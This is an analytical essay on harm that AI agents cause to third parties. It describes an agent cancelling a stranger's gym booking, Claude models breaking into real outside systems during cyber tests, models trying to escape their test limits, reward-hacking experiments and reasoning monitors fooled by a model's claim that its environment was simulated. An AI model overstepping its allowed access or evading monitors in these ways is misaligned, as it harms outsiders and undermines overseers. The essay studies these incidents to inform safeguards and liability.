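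OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values as well as instructions, so that they can use good judgment where the instructions run out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version describes harm minimisation partly as accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. The new version also includes care for "those affected" and a default of following relevant social norms. These provisions could cover people outside the task, such as a stranger on a waitlist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the reorganisation may not change much.

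Anthropic generally ranks being ethical above being helpful, while OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. But OpenAI also sets limits that users can't override, and Anthropic warns that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. Either company's document would give an agent good reason not to cancel a stranger's booking. The documents may differ more on the early bookings that Bird's agent found a way to make, because those might delight the user and each one does little harm.

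### Whether models follow the principles

Both companies acknowledge a gap between their principles and their models' behaviour. Anthropic says in its constitution that Claude may not always live up to it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report, OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec and that it was exploring new ways to train them.

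The Melbourne case is weak evidence of the same gap. Bird's agent ran on Claude, and if the incident took place in April 2026, Anthropic had published its constitution about three months earlier. But nobody has said which version of Claude he used, and the story rests on his account. In the benchmarks of side effects and leaks, agents also took many actions that would conflict with these principles, although the benchmarks measured them against other standards.

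Anthropic's most detailed evidence comes from its September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. After identifying the incidents, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

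In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the systems they were attacking were part of a simulation. It later concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. They had strong evidence that the outside systems were real, but tended to ignore it or explain it away in favour of continuing, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. Anthropic also found that the models were reckless, in that they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

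The researchers tested this by changing the evidence in a transcript and rerunning the model from that point. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the same model that saw individual pieces of evidence without the rest of the transcript were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real.

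Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. In reruns of the original situation, it continued to interact with the target about 69% of the time, often only by reading pages or data. Evidence that the company had existed for years barely changed this rate (67%). A notice on the target system forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

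These two cases call for different remedies. A clear prohibition helps when an agent has wrongly assumed it has permission, but it may help less when the agent can reason that nobody real is affected. An office agent could make a similar mistake by treating an old account as abandoned or a customer list as test data.

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents for newer models. In a scenario where the only solution was outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run the researchers reviewed, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. Sometimes it accepted that the computers were real but dismissed the people as bots.

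These rates probably overstate the danger. The program running the test tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the models were right that they were in a simulation. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are active. But recklessness also appeared in simulated software and data work. Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its test environment in 59% of those runs, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70%, and Mythos 5.1 did so in none.

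A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can make the same mistake as the model. Anthropic found that one set of monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Monitors that blocked harmful actions as they happened did better. An AI judge meant to protect outsiders should therefore check which systems an agent contacted before reading the agent's justification.

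Anthropic trained the models and made the assessment itself, although its willingness to revise its first account counts in its favour. It has also signed an agreement for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently.

### Whether training for success weakens concern for others

Developers usually give a model its principles and then train it on many tasks, rewarding it for success. If breaking a rule helps the model succeed, this training could gradually teach it to ignore its principles about other people.

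Anthropic looked for biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. It found examples, but they did not become more common as training went on. Adding practice tasks designed to teach good behaviour made biased reasoning rarer on a separate test. This suggests that training for success doesn't automatically make a model worse at handling inconvenient evidence.

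Anthropic suspects that the differences between its models in the software and data tests came mainly from reward hacking, which means earning the reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it properly. In one experiment, the company trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking. That version carried out parts of a simulated attack modelled on the one against Hugging Face, while none of the released Anthropic models tested did. The experiment doesn't settle whether such training makes models more reckless.

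The two results are compatible. Training on tasks that a model can only complete honestly may do little damage, while training on tasks that reward cheating seems to make it more willing to cross boundaries elsewhere. But the second result comes from a model trained to show the problem, and Anthropic did not find a single root cause for the real incidents. Neither result shows whether a model becomes less considerate in ordinary ways, such as being more willing to send unwanted emails.

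An agent that practices honestly may still learn nothing about people outside the task if its training environment, like most test environments, contains nobody it could harm. Written principles and some well-chosen practice might make up for that gap, but no published experiment seems to have tested this idea directly.

### Loyalty to the principal

People use an agent because they want something done for them, so if it also looks after everyone else, they may reasonably wonder whether it is still acting in their interest.

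Few people would pay for an agent that gave everyone's interests the same weight as its user's. Such an agent would have no reason to negotiate a tenant's rent, because every dollar the tenant saved would be a dollar the landlord lost. It might also give up the last place in a class because someone else on the list probably wanted it more.

A smaller weight avoids this problem. If the agent values a dollar to anyone else at 10 cents, it still has good reason to negotiate, but it won't cost a stranger 1,000 dollars to save its user 50. It will, however, still cost a stranger 400 dollars for the same saving. In the earlier booking example, the agent would prefer the polite route only if the weight on the stranger's loss exceeded one sixth.

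Human professionals deal with this mostly through duties that limit how they may serve a client. A lawyer argues for one side but may not lie to the court, and a builder follows the fire code without first weighing the neighbours' interests against the client's. Under the constitution's similar rule for negotiations, Claude can seek the lowest rent for the tenant as long as it is honest with the landlord. The user still has an agent that works only for them, within limits they can know in advance.

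Such limits suit side effects particularly well, because a side effect is by definition not part of what the user asked for. An agent that leaves other members' bookings alone can still try to get its user into the class. It is less likely to succeed, since the polite route in the booking example works less than half as often as the pushy one. But the pushy route's extra successes depend on taking something from strangers, and a user who hires a human assistant has no right to those successes either.

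Askell and colleagues prefer judgment to fixed rules in most cases because rules often fail in situations their writers didn't expect, though they accept that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. Being able to spot violations matters a great deal for third parties, since they can't see what the agent is doing. A program can check a log for changes to other people's bookings, but it can't easily check whether an agent gave enough thought to a stranger's feelings. It would make sense to use firm rules for records, accounts and confidential information that belong to others, and judgment for matters such as whether an email is welcome.

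The comparison with professionals has a weakness, however. The fire code applies to all builders and inspectors enforce it, so a builder who follows it doesn't lose every client to one who ignores it. Anthropic and OpenAI can set limits for their own models, but a user who finds an agent too slow because it takes account of third parties may be able to switch to one with fewer limits.

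## Reporting harm back and charging it to those responsible

A user who switches to a pushier agent may not know how it affects other people, and the simplest remedy is to tell the user. Bird asked his agent to reinstate the stranger as soon as he heard about the cancellation. An operator could require every agent to report such effects along with its results, and to offer to undo them where it still can.

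But a user who reads the report can still keep the place in the class, and a user who would feel bad about keeping it can avoid reading the report.

### How many people would rather not know

Economists have measured how often people avoid such knowledge. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, a 2007 paper by Kuang, Dana and Weber, describes an experiment in which one participant chose between 6 dollars and 5 dollars. Choosing 6 gave another participant 1 dollar, while choosing 5 gave that participant 5 as well. When the choosers could see all the payments, 74% took the 5 dollars.

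In another version, a coin toss had decided whether the other person's payments were swapped. If they were, taking 6 dollars was best for both people. Choosers could find out by clicking a button, at no cost. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% never did. When the two people's interests conflicted, only 37% of choosers took the 5 dollars. They included three quarters of the choosers who had clicked the button and none of those who hadn't.

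Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people failed to look simply because they couldn't be bothered to click. They gave each chooser two folders, one that showed the other person's payments and one that hid them, so that looking took no extra effort. The generous share still fell from 78% to 22%, though only 27 people made choices.

Larger samples give similar results. Grossman and Hua pooled 14 studies with 3,332 participants and found that 45% stayed ignorant, with rates from 16% to 73%. In *Ignorance by choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues analysed 33,603 decisions and found that the chance to stay ignorant reduced generous choices by about 16 percentage points. The effect did not appear in a Norwegian sample, and some people who don't look are simply inattentive.

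An agent should therefore report the harm in its main message, not behind a link. In one experiment that Grossman and Hua review, far fewer people stayed ignorant of the other person's payments when the screen showed those payments by default.

The choosers gave up 1 dollar to save someone else 4 dollars. In the booking example, a user who accepts the polite route gives up 0.5 units on average to spare a stranger 3, a ratio of 6 to 1 rather than 4 to 1. If three quarters of users accepted the polite route once they saw the harm, strangers would lose a quarter as much as if every user pushed. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the choosers decided only once, while a user books every week and may get used to the message.

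It is also unclear why people avoid the information. *What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) argues that the original paper left the psychological cause vague, and distinguishes three possible causes, which are fear of looking selfish, a changed view of what is acceptable, and guilt. If people mainly fear looking selfish, a report that only the user sees will have less effect than one the gym also receives.

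### Giving an agent a goal instead of an order

Users can also distance themselves from a harm by leaving the method to the agent. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* with a game in which participants saw ten die rolls and earned 1 cent for every point they reported. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

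| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

Nearly 600 people took part, and a second study with 801 gave almost the same results. People using the dial didn't have to spell out a lie. The instruction "Get me into the class" leaves the method open in much the same way.

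But most people instruct agents in ordinary language, and participants who did that asked for cheating only about a quarter of the time, so the figure from the dial probably overstates how often users of today's agents would ask for something dishonest.

The researchers also gave people and AI models written instructions to cheat as much as possible. People complied in about 25–40% of cases, and the models in about 60–95%. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. An explicit ban on misreporting worked best at the end of the user's message, but a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to put it there.

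Lies in the die game cost the researchers money, but in another of their studies underreporting cost the Red Cross, which received 35% of the earnings that participants declared. On average, participants told AI agents to declare 82.9% of their earnings and human agents to declare 85.0%. This small difference gives little reason to think that people become much greedier when their agent is a machine, and the machine's greater obedience matters more.

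Participants who could see agents' past reports before choosing one preferred dishonest agents. Publishing how each agent treats strangers could therefore help some users find the pushiest agents.

Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation when people delegate in a game where group members risk losing money unless they contribute enough together. The principals in that game share the loss, whereas Bird lost nothing when the stranger did.

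### How a complaint reaches the operator

The people harmed can also complain, but to get an agent changed they must notice the loss, realise that an agent caused it, find its operator and persuade that operator to act. If their chances of success at these four steps were 50%, 40%, 50% and 50%, only 5% of harms would lead to a change. Making one of the 50% steps certain would raise that to only 10%.

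Services can make losses easier to notice. For example, a gym could email members whenever somebody cancels their place. European law already requires organisations to tell people about a personal data breach that puts them at high risk. But the organisation has to know about the breach first, and Tom's employer probably doesn't know what his agent wrote about Priya. Few operators search their records as OpenAI did before notifying more than 100 third parties.

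Recognising an agent is often harder. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Six presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser and connected from home or local IP addresses. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that a site can barely tell an agent from its user when the agent uses the user's own browser.

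Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to make it clear to people when they are dealing directly with an AI system. That should help someone who gets an agent's email, but not someone whose booking disappears because of something an agent did.

#### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is the best-known technical attempt to show websites who is behind automated traffic. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), an agent's operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key on a web domain. The agent signs its requests with the private key, and the site checks each signature against the public key, so an impostor who copies the agent's name will fail the check.

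A valid signature shows who sent a request, but not whether the request was considerate or whether an AI model was involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary script can also use an authenticated agent identity.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, set up a working group on this in October 2025. The group's timetable called for specifications by the end of April 2026 and guidance on good practice by the end of August (IETF, *Web Bot Auth*). The agenda for its 22 July meeting still listed drafts by individual members (IETF, 2026).

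One of these drafts, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), sets out the signing method. The group had not yet adopted it when TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, described it in a newsletter. A rival draft, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), would let sites limit unwanted bots without linking a request to a particular sender. That protects users' privacy and could prevent overload, but a victim would have no identifiable sender to complain to.

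Few agents sign their requests so far. Of the 30 in the index, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent did. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026, but that few were signed at the end of the month. Signing is also voluntary, and *FP-Agent* (2026) describes such systems as ineffective because some agents don't identify themselves. Researchers are trying to recognise those agents from technical traces, which could show that an agent made a booking but not whose agent it was.

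Even a signature usually identifies only the company that runs the agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how such intermediaries hide individual users from the sites they visit. One answer is a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for a customer without giving their name. Rijo (2026) writes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that this ID lets a site act against one account without blocking everyone who uses the same agent. The company that runs the agent could then look up the customer.

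The stranger on the waitlist receives none of this information. Any signature would be in the gym's server logs, so the stranger would have to ask the gym to look for it. In this case, Bird ran his agent himself, so there was no company between him and the gym to sign anything.

#### Where to send the complaint

The internet had conventions for complaints long before AI agents. Many domains have an "abuse" email address, most networks have to register a contact for abuse reports, and some sites publish a file with a contact for security researchers. Complaints sent to these contacts often reach a hosting company that knows nothing about the agent. RubyGems and Hugging Face didn't know whom to call, even though both had skilled security staff. Nobody seems to have counted how many agent operators publish an address for complaints from strangers.

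Incident databases help researchers see patterns, but they don't pass complaints to operators. The AI Incident Database has collected more than a thousand cases since 2020, mostly from news reports, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that searches the news automatically. They can record the Melbourne case because journalists covered it, but a family that couldn't get a restaurant table won't make the news.

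Official reporting rules apply only to more serious harms. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers harms such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure, but not a lost place in a class.

A single complaint can protect many people, because the operator can respond by banning the harmful tactic for every user. If an agent harms 100 people in the same way and each has a 5% chance of reaching the operator, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. The operator needs to check the complaint against its logs, because people may be mistaken or may want to hurt a competitor, but a time and a booking number would make that quick. The operator also needs a reason to act, since the tactic makes its product more successful.

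### Charging for harm that victims rarely trace

Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, can supply that reason by making someone in the arrangement bear the stranger's loss. In the booking example, a charge $D$ on the operator works like the points a user takes off a rating. The charge multiplied by $p$, the share of harms that victims trace, must exceed the pushy route's advantage of 0.5 units. If victims trace one harm in twenty, the charge must exceed 10 units, although the stranger lost only 3. Ordinary damages, which only cover the loss, would average 0.15 units per pushy booking, leaving the pushy route ahead by 0.35.

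A charge slightly above 10 stops this trick but not a more profitable one. If another trick gained the user 1 unit and also cost a stranger 3, it would still pay. For the operator to bear the whole loss on average, the charge has to be the harm divided by the share traced:

$$D=\frac{H}{p}=\frac{3}{1/20}=60.$$

| Share of harms traced | Charge that cancels the 0.5 advantage | Charge that covers the full loss on average |
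|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 10 | 60 |
| 1 in 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 6 |
| All | 0.5 | 3 |

Once victims can trace more than one harm in six, such high charges are unnecessary, because ordinary damages of 3 units are enough to make the polite route better.

Courts would rarely order a charge of 60 for a loss of 3. US courts can add punitive damages, but the Supreme Court said in 2003 that these should seldom reach ten times the actual loss. Such damages also usually require seriously bad conduct, which is hard to show when nobody intended the harm. Many European courts don't award them, so a large charge there would normally have to come from a regulator.

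High charges also give operators a reason to hide harm. If an operator could cut the share of harms traced to it from one in twenty to one in a hundred by deleting its logs, a charge of 60 units would cost it an average of 0.6 units per pushy booking instead of 3. The law can punish operators for destroying records and charge less to those that report harm themselves. An operator that expects to pay an average of 3 units if it stays silent has a reason to report the harm if doing so costs slightly less.

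### Small losses and empty pockets

The 10,000 people who got an unwanted email in the earlier example each lost about 11 cents' worth of time, too little for any of them to sue over. A regulator can charge the sender for the combined loss of 1,100 dollars, but only if it hears about the losses. US law on commercial email takes this approach by letting regulators, states and internet providers sue, but not ordinary recipients.

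A law can also set a fixed sum that victims may claim without proving a loss. The US law on telemarketing allows $500 for each unlawful call. At that rate, the 10,000 emails would cost the sender $5 million, or about 4,500 times the harm. A fixed sum makes suing worthwhile, but it has to be much smaller if one mistake by an agent can reach thousands of people.

Courts have taken different views of small burdens. In 2000, a US federal court ordered Bidder's Edge, a site that compared online auctions, to stop its crawler from visiting eBay. The crawler made about 100,000 requests a day, at most around 1.5% of eBay's traffic, but the judge reasoned that others would do the same if the court allowed it. The same reasoning is sensible for agents that each add only a small load.

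California's Supreme Court was less receptive in 2003, when Intel sued a former employee who had emailed thousands of its staff. The emails hadn't damaged or slowed Intel's computers, and the court decided that distracting Intel's staff was not an injury to the computers. A company whose staff waste hours on polite emails from AI agents would face the same obstacle if it brought that type of claim.

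A charge has no effect beyond what the defendant can pay. If Bird could pay at most 5 units, a charge of 60 would work like a charge of 5. At one harm in twenty, he would expect to pay 0.25 units per booking, so he would still do better with the pushy route. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer that has to pay the full 60 can raise the premium for an agent with broad permissions and no logs. Insurance does not help with operators nobody can identify, such as the person behind the agent that attacked Shambaugh.

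### What the law covers

The law of agency deals with people who act on behalf of others. In the US and many other countries, employers generally have to pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even wrongs the employer had forbidden, but someone who hires an independent contractor usually doesn't have to pay for the contractor's wrongs. Anyone who carelessly chooses or supervises an agent can still be liable for that carelessness, and a principal can take on responsibility for an agent's act by approving it afterwards. If Bird kept the early bookings once he knew how his agent had got them, he did something close to approving what it did.

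The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, defines agency as a relationship that both sides agree to and treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. A victim would normally have to show that a person was careless. If the law treated AI agents like employees, the victim would only have to show that the agent had done wrong while working for someone.

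Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify problems with AI agents, such as an agent knowing more than its principal or having too much discretion. The usual solutions are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but Kolt doubts they will work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at a speed and scale nobody can follow. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible and to assign liability.

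Desai and Riedl (2026, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*) think that applying agency law directly to software is a mistake, partly because the law disciplines human agents by threatening them. A human agent who has permission to spend 100 dollars and spends 150 may have to pay the other 50 (Riedl and Desai, 2025, *AI Agents and the Law*), but software has no money to lose.

Desai and Riedl instead use agency law to identify harms for engineers to prevent through training and APIs, the interfaces through which programs use a service. An interface that let members cancel only their own bookings would have protected the stranger in Melbourne. This is the best solution where it works, because nobody has to trace anything. But it depends on thousands of services building good interfaces, and an interface can't detect whether an email is welcome.

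The two positions are compatible, since one is mostly about preventing harm and the other about who is responsible for it. Both also have to deal with agency law's emphasis on loyalty to the principal, because a perfectly loyal booking agent could be even worse for strangers. The law's disclosure rules are more useful to third parties. Riedl and Desai want agents to tell third parties whom they are acting for, which would let complaints reach the principal more directly.

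#### The EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers must pay for damage from defects even if they were not careless, and the victim doesn't need to have bought the product. Victims who can't see inside an agent can benefit from two provisions: courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes one too hard to prove.

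But the directive covers only some kinds of loss:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except property used only for work and the defective product itself
- destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes.

Under this directive, a stranger may have a claim if an agent deletes their family photos from a shared folder, but someone who loses a place in a class, waits for a slow website or has to delete 40 emails does not. A disclosure like the one about Priya's chemotherapy isn't enough by itself for a claim either, although European data protection law can provide compensation for distress. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may cover much of the software that individuals use to run agents at home.

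In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made fault easier to prove in other cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The remaining directive therefore helps most with the rarest side effects. People harmed by the common ones must rely on national law, which often doesn't help either, because many countries' negligence rules don't compensate financial losses unless there is also an injury or damaged property.

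#### Decided cases

In a case that Desai and Riedl cite, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable in 2024 after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the passenger was a customer, had a record of the conversation and knew whom to sue.

Job applicants are more like third parties. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company whose software screens applications for employers, claiming that it discriminated against him. In July 2024 a US federal judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling allowed an outsider to pursue a claim against the software company instead of each employer separately, but it didn't decide whether anyone had discriminated.

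Large platforms can also sue over agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent had disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. A person who loses a waitlist place to an agent doesn't have the logs or lawyers that let Amazon bring such a case.

### Users, operators or developers

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical agent that buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan when a user asks it to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the agent could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have refused to let the agent buy things, so each can blame the others. The paper recommends that at least one person or organisation be accountable for every direct harm that would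 otherwise go uncompensated.

The best argument for charging users is that they choose the task and benefit from the result. If they never pay for harm, they have an incentive to pick the most aggressive agent, as participants in the study by Köbis and colleagues did. Liability would also discourage vague instructions that make harm more likely. But users often can't tell what method an agent will choose, and many couldn't pay for serious harm.

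Operators can usually prevent harm most cheaply. If an engineer spends 5,000 dollars' worth of time on a rule against touching other people's bookings, and the agent makes a million bookings, the rule costs half a cent per booking. A user who spends three minutes reading each booking's log loses a dollar's worth of time per booking. Operators also keep the logs, set the permissions and can see when hundreds of agents write to the same person.

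Developers can protect the most people, because a change in how they train a model can make every agent that uses it safer. They are also more likely than small operators to be able to pay for harm. But they don't know how each operator has connected the model to email, calendars and payments, and they may respond to broad liability by restricting harmless uses or refusing to release models openly.

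Operators seem the best party to charge by default for side effects like those in Melbourne, since the harm usually depends on what the agent is allowed to access and what its operator checks. The victim would need to find only the operator, who could then recover the money from the developer if the model was defective, or from the user if the user had asked for the harm.

For companies that deal with each other regularly, whether operators or developers are liable matters less than it seems. Operators who have to pay can demand better models or charge riskier users more, and developers who have to pay can raise their prices or require operators to keep logs. These adjustments work only if the parties have contracts and money. Bird was his own operator, so operator liability would have fallen on him, and the stranger's best chance of being compensated for a serious loss might have been a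 claim against the model's developer.
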